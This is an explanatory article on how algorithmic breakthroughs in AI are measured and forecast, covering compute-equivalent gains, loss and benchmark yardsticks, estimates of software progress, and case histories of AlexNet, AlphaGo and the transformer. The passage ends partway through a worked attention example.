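# Algorithmic breakthroughs in AI memory and reasoning, and whether they can be foreseen

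## Algorithmic breakthroughs and how their effect on AI progress is measured

An algorithmic breakthrough in artificial intelligence (AI) is a new method, architecture or training recipe that yields a large gain in capability for the same computing power, or that makes capability grow faster from then on. Examples include the transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, and the training method behind reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Computing power, the other main driver of progress, is easier to forecast than breakthroughs because analysts can count chips, data centres and budgets some years ahead, but cannot count future ideas in the same way. A forecaster can leave breakthroughs out or fold them into an average yearly rate, but either choice depends on a view of how often they happen and how much they increase capability.

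### How a language model is made

A language model is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are random at the start of training, and so are the predictions. In the first stage, pretraining, the model processes trillions of tokens of text and code. After each batch, an optimisation procedure adjusts every weight slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable.

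The loss measures a model's error in pretraining. It is the average of −ln *p* over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 (ln 2), and one that is always certain and right has a loss of zero. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as though two tokens were equally likely each time. A model that predicts text well can also be used to compress it, because text the model can largely guess takes few bits to store. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways to harness the intelligence that comes out of training such a compressor on a very large body of data.

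Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as solving a mathematics problem or fixing a broken program, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that models learn to solve scientific problems, write code and behave as useful and harmless assistants at this stage. Researchers use the word post-training for everything that happens to a model between pretraining and release.

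A model's weights normally stay fixed once it is in use. It produces an answer one token at a time, adding each new token to the text and computing the next one from the extended text. The only information it can use is what is stored in its weights and the text in its context window, which has a limited length.

Three things go into training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations, and for pretraining it comes to roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion weights that trains on 1.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10²⁴ operations. Data matters through its quantity and also through its quality. Algorithms cover the rest: the design of the network, the optimisation procedure, the way the training is organised. A formula known as a scaling law, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress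 in Language Models*, take as their starting point, ties the first two together:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss, and E is the part that no amount of training removes, because text is not fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow, though each further reduction takes a larger increase in size than the last. Better algorithms change the constants, and some may change the exponents α and β. Changing the exponents matters more because the benefit then increases with size.

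### Turning a better method into a number

Suppose an old method needs 10²⁴ operations to reach a certain level of performance and a new one needs 2.5 × 10²³. The compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of these numbers, 4. A lab that uses the full 10²⁴ operations with the new method gets a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁴ with the old one, and this larger figure is the effective compute. An essay in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, describes capability as a line that rises with training compute on a logarithmic scale. A better method shifts the line to the left, and the size of the shift represents the gain.

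That works neatly only if the old and new lines are parallel, and often they are not. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented but realistic example: a mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token, might be worth a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. Anyone who quotes a scale-dependent gain like this has to give the level of compute at which it holds.

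The choice also affects what companies report. In Davidson's illustration, again with made-up numbers, a lab trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. Using the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the lab estimates that they would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the newer model, and it records a gain of about 3. Part of that gain arises only because the lab used the new methods with three times as much compute. To exclude that part, the lab would train a model with the 2026 methods at the 2025 budget and estimate how much compute the older methods would have needed to match it. In the example they would have needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the gain drops to 2.5. Davidson guesses that companies repeat the calculation every few months, in which case the inflation at each step is small, but it could be very large over a decade of growth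 in compute.

A compute-equivalent gain is also partly hypothetical whenever the new model is better than anything before it. No one has trained a model using the older method with enough compute to match the new one, so the comparison relies on extrapolating the older method's performance curve. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, greatly reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. But, as the Epoch essay points out, it doesn't let the developer of the strongest model surpass that model with the same compute.

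### Yardsticks and what each one misses

Measuring a gain in compute at a fixed level of performance requires a way to define that level. Pretraining loss is the oldest candidate. It falls smoothly, it saturates later than exam scores, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning starts. In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's losses since GPT-3.5 and proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on this measure. Overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and below 0.8 for recent models. The models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76.

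These numbers mean little outside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that loss depends on the test text and on how the model splits text into tokens, and OpenAI's test set comes from its own code. A developer could also make the loss look bad on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, but it could still do nearly any job.

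The more serious defect for studying breakthroughs is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan answered Pachocki's article in December 2026 with Anthropic's loss curve and scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal index of general capability. The following figures come from 机器之心's detailed Chinese account of his answer, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The two companies' losses are on different scales.

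| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the best loss of the four OpenAI models but scores lower than o1 and o3. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) cautions that test settings varied between the two companies, so comparisons within one company's models, like these, are safer than comparisons across companies. Mowshowitz interprets OpenAI's curve as evidence that its progress from 2023 to late 2025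 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as the exception. Loss alone would have shown very little progress during those years.

Tests of finished models do capture the effects of reinforcement learning, but a single test becomes less useful as scores approach its maximum. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Understanding AI reports scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, close to the 25% expected from guessing, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have largely stopped reporting MMLU results.

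The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by combining many benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives each model one number for capability and each benchmark two, a difficulty and a slope. A model's expected score on a benchmark is near chance when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, and close to 100% when it is far above. In between, the score rises along an S-shaped curve, at a rate set by the slope. Fitting all these numbers at once to results from around 40 benchmarks and 200 models puts the models on one scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmarks, much as chess ratings rank players who have never played each other.

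A drawback of the index is that it treats capability as one quantity, so a model that improves enormously at one kind of work and not at all at others gets a moderate rise in score. The index also has the faults of the underlying tests, above all that developers can tune models to do well on them. Its units have no meaning outside the index.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, uses an easily understood measure called the time horizon. This is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability, usually 50%. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take people an hour, its horizon is about an hour. *anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* objects that METR's longer tasks also differ in kind, since the short ones tend to be simple web searches and the long ones machine-learning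 projects that require expert knowledge. A rising horizon may therefore reflect more knowledge or better programming as well as a greater ability to sustain long work, and a breakthrough in only one of these would be hard to identify.

### Jumps, slopes and kinds of surprise

A breakthrough can raise capability once (a level jump) or raise the speed at which capability grows (a slope change), and the difference matters considerably for forecasts. For illustration, if effective compute grew tenfold a year, a one-off fourfold gain would bring every later model forward by about seven months. If growth instead rose from tenfold to twentyfold a year, the lead would be under four months after one year, would match that of the one-off gain after two, and would keep widening.

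OpenAI's loss curve appears to have steepened. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the published data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. This result calls for caution because the second line covers less than a year, and the philosopher Toby Ord, whom Mowshowitz cites, suspects a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts that but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI describes the test set as small. Radar Digital reports that the indices of finished models did not accelerate to the same degree. The Epoch index had an earlier break in 2024, when its slope roughly doubled around the arrival of reasoning models, according to nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*.

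A quick succession of level jumps looks the same as a slope change while it lasts, and no statistical fit can distinguish the two from the data points alone. A fit can still detect faster progress early. In simulations by Ho, Denain and colleagues, a doubling in the speed of progress became reliably detectable within two to three months.

A breakthrough can also surprise people in several ways. The idea may be new, or a familiar idea may start to work at an unexpected time. People may also foresee both the idea and its timing but misjudge the size of its effect. A forecast can be right about one of these and wrong about another. Pachocki, for instance, considers a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining possible as early as 2027, and Lorica adds that Pachocki expects AI itself to contribute to them. Pachocki also gives a range of loss, about 0.68 to 0.7, at which to expect further transformative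 capabilities. Pachocki is therefore forecasting timing and, loosely, size, but not which ideas will produce the advances.

Size is perhaps the hardest of the three, because small experiments are a poor guide to it. The Epoch essay cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations look promising at small scale but disappoint at large scale. It also describes innovations that work only at larger scale, such as training for reasoning, which would probably have done little for a model as weak as GPT-2. Even a correct forecast of a model's loss leaves its abilities uncertain. In a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky said that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart.

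### How fast software improves

Individual breakthroughs are part of broader software progress. Software progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, due to better algorithms and better data combined. Published estimates range from about threefold to about sixtyfold a year.

The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues is the historical baseline. It covers only pretraining, from 2012 to 2023, and uses 231 models with known results on standard collections of text. Its model is the scaling law above, with each year treated as multiplying both the number of weights and the amount of data by a constant factor. Since compute is proportional to the product of the two, adding their growth rates gives the growth rate of effective compute. The compute needed for a fixed loss halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months, which is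 close to a factor of 3 a year. Growth in actual compute contributed more to the total improvement over the period than algorithms did.

That study also tested versions of the law in which the exponents could change, so that progress would depend on scale. These fitted the data almost as well as the chosen version, so the evidence could not clearly distinguish steady improvement at every model size from improvement that appears mainly in large models.

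Ho, Denain and colleagues repeated the exercise in December 2025, using capabilities instead of loss. They combined the Epoch index with estimates of training compute to work out how much of the rise in frontier capabilities could be explained by more compute. The rest corresponds to a roughly sixfold reduction each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability. According to the Epoch essay, other methods in the same paper gave yearly reductions of 20 times and 10 times, the second with a range of 2 to 400.

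*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest of the well-known figures. For each of several levels on a widely used index, Scher found the successive models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any before them, and drew a line through them. The median slope of these lines is 16× a year and a weighted average is 60×. Scher's own expectation for the following year was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. The average is so far above the median because a few lines are extremely steep. One of them, the Epoch essay notes, implies a rate of 30,000× a year. In another case, GPT-5 matched Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the compute, which would compound to a factor of more than 200 million over a full year. A more natural reading than such rapid discovery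 is that one lab had used its compute less efficiently than the other.

Scher also differs from the earlier studies in measuring *catch-up*, the speed at which others can reproduce an existing capability with the help of distillation and the knowledge that it is possible. This speed is relevant to how fast AI spreads, but it is probably too high an estimate of how far a new idea moves the frontier.

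The Epoch essay gives a best guess of 10× a year, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Its author, who helped produce several of these estimates, says the guess might change from one day to the next. gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 OpenAI model, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU. A simple comparison of models in this family gives a lower estimate of 2× to 5× a year.

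The essay reports Parker Whitfill's objection that the statistical methods treat software as equally good at every lab on a given date, which is clearly false. If the labs with the best software also have the most chips, the analysis attributes to compute some capability that came from software, and so underestimates software progress. If labs with few chips have the best software, it overestimates software progress. Whitfill calculated that the true rate could be as much as nine times slower than one of the published estimates, and the essay's author, who co-wrote that estimate, calls the rebuttal potentially devastating. The objection does not show that progress is slow, but it does mean that the narrower uncertainty intervals in this literature deserve little trust.

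DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, came almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved 10× a year, it would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, yet the two designs are recognisably related. The AI researcher Beren Millidge has argued that most of the difference comes from the training data. Developers once trained on raw web pages, but now they filter and mix their sources carefully, generate synthetic text for the skills they want, and pay heavily for material from specialists. One supplier, Surge AI, had revenue of over a billion dollars. Better data can greatly reduce the compute a model needs. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capability for about 3% of the training compute.

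The Epoch essay accepts much of this argument but notes that some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found rapid progress. Its other explanation is scale-dependence, meaning that some innovations become more valuable as compute grows. In one set of experiments, two such innovations accounted for most of the measured gain. Data seems the better explanation for the most recent period the essay considers, when capabilities rose without much growth in training compute. Under either explanation, a rate of 10× a year is not evidence that labs make a tenfold discovery every year. That rate could come from thousands of small improvements to data or from a single old breakthrough whose benefit grows with compute.

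Kaplan's article gives figures that outsiders lack. As 机器之心 reports, Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in the past few years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 in April 2026 and 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2, its strongest released model. Kaplan's claim about algorithmic progress reverses the finding for 2012 to 2023, when compute contributed more than algorithms, but it is a company's judgement about its own models, and the article gives no comparable breakdown of the two contributions. Kaplan still describes compute as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. Labs now use it to test ideas, generate synthetic data and run reinforcement learning, and very little of that compute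 appears in the operation count of a single training run.

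## Image recognition in 2012 and Go in 2016

In 2012 a neural network later named AlexNet won the leading contest in image recognition with an error rate more than a third below the previous winner's. Four years later Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Both results surprised many specialists. In both cases new methods and more powerful hardware arrived together, so it takes some work to find out how much the algorithms contributed.

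### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of over 15 million labelled photographs in roughly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor, began planning it in 2006, against conventional wisdom (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). Her group gathered pictures from the internet and paid online gig workers to label them. The result was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier image dataset.

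An annual contest began in 2010 with a subset of about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. For each test image, a program makes five guesses at the object shown. The top-5 error is the share of test images for which all five guesses are wrong. Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, give these results:

| Year | Entry | Method | Top-5 error |
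|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC (winner) | Hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 | XRCE (winner) | Hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 | ISI (runner-up) | Hand-designed features | 26.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet (winner) | Deep convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai (winner) | Several deep convolutional networks | 11.7% |

The systems with hand-designed features worked in two stages. Programmers wrote formulas that turned an image into a long list of numbers describing its edges, textures and colours. A fairly simple classifier then learned which lists went with which category. Only the classifier learned from the training images, so the quality of the system depended on how well people had designed the formulas.

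### How AlexNet worked

AlexNet started from raw pixels and learned both stages from examples. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, two graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. Their 2012 paper, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describes an eight-layer network with 60 million weights.

The first five layers are convolutional. A convolutional layer has a set of filters, each a small grid of weights, and slides every filter across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values under the filter by the weights and adds the products, so the total is large wherever the filter's pattern occurs. AlexNet's first layer has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels and moves them four pixels at a time. Later convolutional layers apply filters to the output of earlier ones, so they can detect combinations of patterns.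 A filter keeps the same weights at every position, so the network needs far fewer weights than one with a separate weight for each connection. Each unit in the last three layers connects to every unit in the layer before it, and the final layer gives a probability for each of the 1,000 categories.

The team trained the network with backpropagation, which starts from the error at the output and works back through the layers, calculating how a small change in each weight would change that error. They made about 90 passes through the 1.2 million images, which took five to six days on two consumer graphics cards. The computer was in Krizhevsky's bedroom at his parents' house. Graphics chips (GPUs) suit this work because they do many multiplications in parallel.

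A network this large was hard to train, and several tricks helped. Each unit applies a simple function to its total before passing on the result. Older networks used S-shaped functions, which flatten out for large inputs and so slow learning. AlexNet used max(0, *x*), which keeps rising as the input grows. In a test on a smaller network, this change alone cut the training steps needed to reach a 25% training error by a factor of six.

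The other difficulty was overfitting, in which a network memorises its training images and does badly on new ones. The team enlarged the dataset by cutting slightly smaller patches out of each image at 32 × 32 positions and mirroring them, which gave 2,048 variants of each picture. It also used dropout, which switches off each unit in two of the large final layers with probability one half at every training step, so that no unit can depend on particular others being present. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, but without it the network overfitted badly.

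### Old ideas with enough data and compute

Most of this was not new in 2012. Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams had popularised backpropagation in 1986. Soon afterwards, Yann LeCun, then a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, showed that convolutional networks trained with it could read handwritten digits. The max(0, *x*) function dated from 2010 at the latest. Dropout was recent, but it came from Hinton's group. DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, had already used graphics chips and won four image recognition contests in 2011. According to Hsu, DanNet did not change the field because its datasets were small.

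In a prologue to the 2017 reprint of *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto team attributes the long delay to a lack of labelled data and computing power, and calls Li's dataset the essential missing ingredient. Many researchers in the 1980s had instead concluded that deep networks were too difficult to train from random starting weights.

The team's measurements mostly support this explanation. Normalising the outputs of neighbouring filters cut the top-5 error by 1.2 percentage points, and changing how the network condensed its intermediate results cut it by 0.3. Spreading a larger network over two graphics cards cut it by 1.2 points, and averaging five trained networks cut it by 1.8. Even if these effects add up, they come to 4.5 points, less than half of the lead of almost 10 points over the runner-up. Most of the lead therefore came from having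 a large convolutional network at all. But the newer techniques made such a network practical to train. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with networks this large using the older activation functions. AlexNet was mainly an old idea that now had enough data and compute, and recent algorithmic work had reduced how much of each it needed.

But hardware does not explain why most of the field was pursuing other approaches, because almost any research group could afford two consumer graphics cards. Most vision researchers believed that a vision system needed careful design by hand, and at about this time a leading conference rejected a paper by LeCun's group on the grounds that neural networks gave no insight into how to design such a system. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* adds that ImageNet received little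 attention in its first years, and that many people had doubted Nvidia's CUDA, the software that made graphics chips usable for other tasks.

Sutskever was one of the few who expected the result. He believed that neural networks would keep improving with more data, and in 2011 he persuaded Krizhevsky to try ImageNet. When Krizhevsky presented the work in Florence in October 2012, veteran researchers were unconvinced, but LeCun called it a turning point. The doubters changed their minds quickly, and in the 2013 contest the vast majority of entries used deep convolutional networks.

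### How large the jump was

Extending the earlier trend would have missed AlexNet, but by less than its reputation suggests. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures how many years ahead of the earlier trend a new result arrived, with ten years as the threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The winning error rate fell by 2.4 percentage points between 2010 and 2011. At that pace, it would have been 23.4% in 2012 and would have reached AlexNet's 16.4% only in about 2015, which puts AlexNet three years ahead. Errors usually become harder to remove as fewer remain, so curves that flatten are more plausible than a straight line. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the lead at four years using the logarithm of the error rate and at six using its reciprocal.

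All three figures rest on a trend with only two earlier points, so the choice of curve is close to arbitrary. The method also measures only the jump. The winning error fell by about 9% in 2011, 36% in 2012 and another 29% in 2013, and Russakovsky and colleagues report that it almost halved again in 2014. After a one-off jump in level, the later reductions would have returned to their old size. They stayed larger for at least two more years, which looks more like a change in slope, although the number of teams also grew and their effort may explain part of the speed-up.

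Later algorithms reached AlexNet's level of performance with much less compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a copy of AlexNet and a series of newer designs to the same top-5 accuracy, 79.1%, and counted the operations each one used. The best design of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the required compute halved about every 16 months. Over the same period, the original rate of Moore's law, the historical trend in chip density, would have given an 11-fold improvement in hardware. Most researchers who saw the result found it surprisingly high.

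The gain came in steps. GoogLeNet, from 2014, was 4.3 times as efficient as AlexNet. It used more operations on each image but needed only an eleventh as many passes through the data. Later designs brought the factor to 11, 21, 25 and finally 44. Hernandez and Brown credit several techniques for this, including connections that skip layers, normalising the values inside the network, sparser connections and automated searches for better designs. The celebrated VGG design, also from 2014, eventually became more accurate than AlexNet but needed more compute to reach every level of accuracy along the way.

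The factor of 44 is imprecise. The copy of AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have made the factor 30. Changing the size of the weight adjustments more smoothly during training often raised the measured efficiency of the newer designs by a factor of two to four.

More importantly, the measurement starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own compute-equivalent gain over older systems. Nobody has measured that gain, and hand-designed systems might not have reached the same accuracy at any realistic scale. Hernandez and Brown argue that breakthroughs that first create a capability may bring gains of a factor of 100 or more, so their figure may strongly underestimate algorithmic progress. The factor of 100 is their reasoned guess.

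### How AlphaGo chose a move

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. A player usually has a couple of hundred legal moves, so a program cannot examine every line of play. It also cannot tell who is ahead simply by counting stones. From 2006 the best programs relied on Monte Carlo tree search. They played thousands of quick, largely random games from the current position to the end and favoured the moves that led to more wins.

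Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) added two kinds of neural network to this search in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*. Both are convolutional, like AlexNet, and process the board as though it were a 19 × 19 image. The policy network gives each possible move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to predict the moves in a large collection of human games from an internet Go server. They then had a copy play against earlier versions of itself and trained it to make the winning side's moves more likely. The value network estimates the chance of winning from a given position. It learned from positions in the self-play games, each labelled with the eventual winner.

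During a game, AlphaGo repeated four steps many times before each move:

1. Starting from the current position, it followed the tree of moves it had already examined. At every branch it took the move with the highest score, which in simplified form is Q + c·P/(1 + N). Q is the move's average result so far, P its probability according to the policy network, N the number of times the search has tried it, and c a constant.
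2. On reaching a position at the edge of the tree, it extended the tree and used the policy network to assign probabilities to the next moves.
3. It evaluated the position in two ways, with the value network and with one fast game played to the end by a simpler policy, and took the average.
4. It passed this result back along the path and updated Q and N for each move on it.

When time ran out, it played the move it had examined most often. To illustrate step 1 with invented numbers, let c be 1. A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.4 and nine earlier tries scores 0.54. A move with an average of 0.50, a probability of 0.1 and one earlier try scores 0.55, so the search tries it next. The search thus favours moves the policy network rates highly but keeps returning to moves it has rarely tried.

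Silver and colleagues explain that the policy network reduces the breadth of the search by focusing it on plausible moves, and the value network reduces its depth by evaluating positions before the game is over. Earlier programs had used only shallow policies or simple weighted sums for these jobs. Tree search, convolutional networks and learning from self-play were all familiar by 2015, so the new parts were the two deep networks and the way they fitted into the search.

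### What experts had expected

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a three-time European champion, in all five formal games they played in October 2015. Fan Hui won two of five informal games, which allowed less time per move. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional of much higher rank, four games to one, as Science News' *Year in review* (2016) reports. According to Fortune (2016), AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game baffled Lee.

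Silver and colleagues announced the victory over Fan Hui as a feat "previously thought to be at least a decade away". The best-known source for that view is Rémi Coulom, who designed Crazy Stone, one of the strongest earlier Go programs. In 2014 he told Wired that a win over top players might take another ten years, but it took two. His estimate was a personal judgement, and other specialists disagreed with it.

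*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), a review published on the eve of the match with Lee, collects several of these dissenting views. Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, said in early 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years away. At a meeting of game AI specialists at about the same time, participants generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another large company could speed up progress. In 2011, Hiroshi Yamashita had extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs to superhuman play in 2015, which was only about a year too early.

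AlphaGo's win came slightly later than this trend line predicted and eight years earlier than Coulom estimated. This comparison makes the trend line look a little better than it should, because progress slowed after 2011 and Brundage concedes that an updated forecast would probably have given a later date. Brundage had also publicly disputed Coulom's pessimism before the result, and nobody had carried out a proper survey of experts. The evidence therefore supports only the weaker claim that forecasts of a decade were common enough to make the win a surprise, but a simple extrapolation was more accurate than the most quoted expert.

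More warnings came in the months before the announcement. Researchers at Facebook added deep networks to tree search in their program darkforest, which raised it by two or three amateur ranks. An experimental version of Zen, another leading program, briefly reached a still higher rank, reportedly also with neural networks. Several groups had therefore found the general idea, and anyone following these programs could have expected rapid progress, though probably not a win over Lee within months.

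### Counting the hardware

AlphaGo used far more hardware than its rivals. For the match with Fan Hui, it ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Programs at a 2014 event had run on two-core laptops. Brundage found no earlier program that used more than about 36 CPUs, although the largest version of Facebook's program used 64 GPUs. A chart of Go strength over time therefore reflects both better algorithms and more hardware.

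In DeepMind's own tests, running the same algorithm on more hardware raised AlphaGo's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, or from amateur to professional strength. A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about three games in four. Brundage judges that AlphaGo at the bottom of that range, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than the rival programs Crazy Stone and Zen. This comparison is somewhat unfair to AlphaGo, which had two seconds per move, while its rivals' ratings came from games with about five seconds per move.

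Other evidence shows a substantial algorithmic gain as well. Without search, AlphaGo's networks played at about the level of the best existing programs, which simulated thousands of games for each move. Deep networks had moved much of the computation from the game to training. Still, the algorithmic gain was considerably smaller than the leap from Crazy Stone to the machine that beat Fan Hui suggests. Brundage also extended DeepMind's hardware curve to the longer thinking time of the Lee match and estimated a rating of about 3,500 points, roughly Lee's level. DeepMind also improved the program between the Fan and Lee matches, so the result against Lee cannot confirm that estimate.

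In early 2016, it was also unclear whether AlphaGo depended on its collection of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, showed in 2017 that human games were unnecessary by learning from self-play alone. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. Hernandez and Brown calculate that about a year later another program, AlphaZero, reached AlphaGo Zero's level with an eighth of the compute. They also guess that matching the original AlphaGo by scaling up DeepMind's 2013 method for playing video games could have required 1,000 times as much compute or more.

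AI Impacts did not include Go in its studies of discontinuities, so there is no figure in years to compare with AlexNet's. In chess, it found no jump of more than ten years in the best program's rating between 1984 and 2018. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, Grace's study for the same group, dates superhuman play to 2017 and finds that programs took more than 30 years to reach it from beginner level. Programs spent most of that time in the amateur ranks, and AlphaGo crossed the professional range in under two years.

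The size of the project partly explains that speed. Between 15 and 20 people worked on AlphaGo, compared with one or two on Facebook's program. A trend based on small teams with modest machines doesn't account for a large company's decision to enter the field, which was harder to predict from Go ratings than the programs' steady improvement.

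## The transformer, 2017

The transformer is a neural network design that eight researchers, most of them at Google, published in June 2017 as a better way to translate text. Unlike AlexNet and AlphaGo, it did not win a famous contest. Its advantage over older designs was moderate in small models but grew as developers used more compute, and much of the gain therefore came years later.

### A memory of fixed size

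Before 2017 the usual network for text was recurrent. It processes tokens in order and keeps a state, a list of numbers that stands for everything so far. At each token it computes a new state from the old one:

hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current token and hₜ is the state after it. The list never gets longer, so information about the first token shares the same space with information about every token since. The best-known version is long short-term memory (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997. It adds gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that the network learns to set. They control how much of each number in the state to keep or overwrite. Gates help information last longer, but the state still has a fixed size.

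Translation showed the limits of this design. In a typical 2014 system, one recurrent network (the encoder) compressed the source sentence into a single list of numbers, and another (the decoder) produced the translation from that list. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, trained such a system with 1,000 numbers in its state and found that quality dropped sharply as sentences got longer. One English test sentence described a doctor's right to admit patients, based on the doctor's status as a health care worker. The French translation started well but at the end replaced the doctor's status with someone's state of health.

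Their remedy was to keep the encoder's state at every word. For each word of the translation, the decoder takes a weighted average of all these states, and it learns which source words to weight heavily. They called this attention. Attention raised the score on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations from 0 to 100, from 17.8 to 26.8, and quality no longer fell for sentences of 50 words or more. The encoder and decoder were still recurrent networks.

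### How attention works

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the recurrence and kept the attention. In a transformer every token has its own list of numbers, which each layer revises using information from other tokens. An attention layer multiplies a token's list by three sets of weights to get a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information that would be useful at that position, the key represents the kind available there, and the value is the information itself. For all tokens together, the calculation is:

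Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row per token, and d is the length of a key. QKᵀ holds the dot product of every query with every key, which is large when the two match. Softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by raising *e* to each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

An example with invented numbers uses the three tokens "the dog barked" and keys of length 4, so √d is 2. The query for "barked" is (2, 0, 1, 0).

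| Token | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| dog | (2, 0, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| barked | (0, 1, 2, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 10) |

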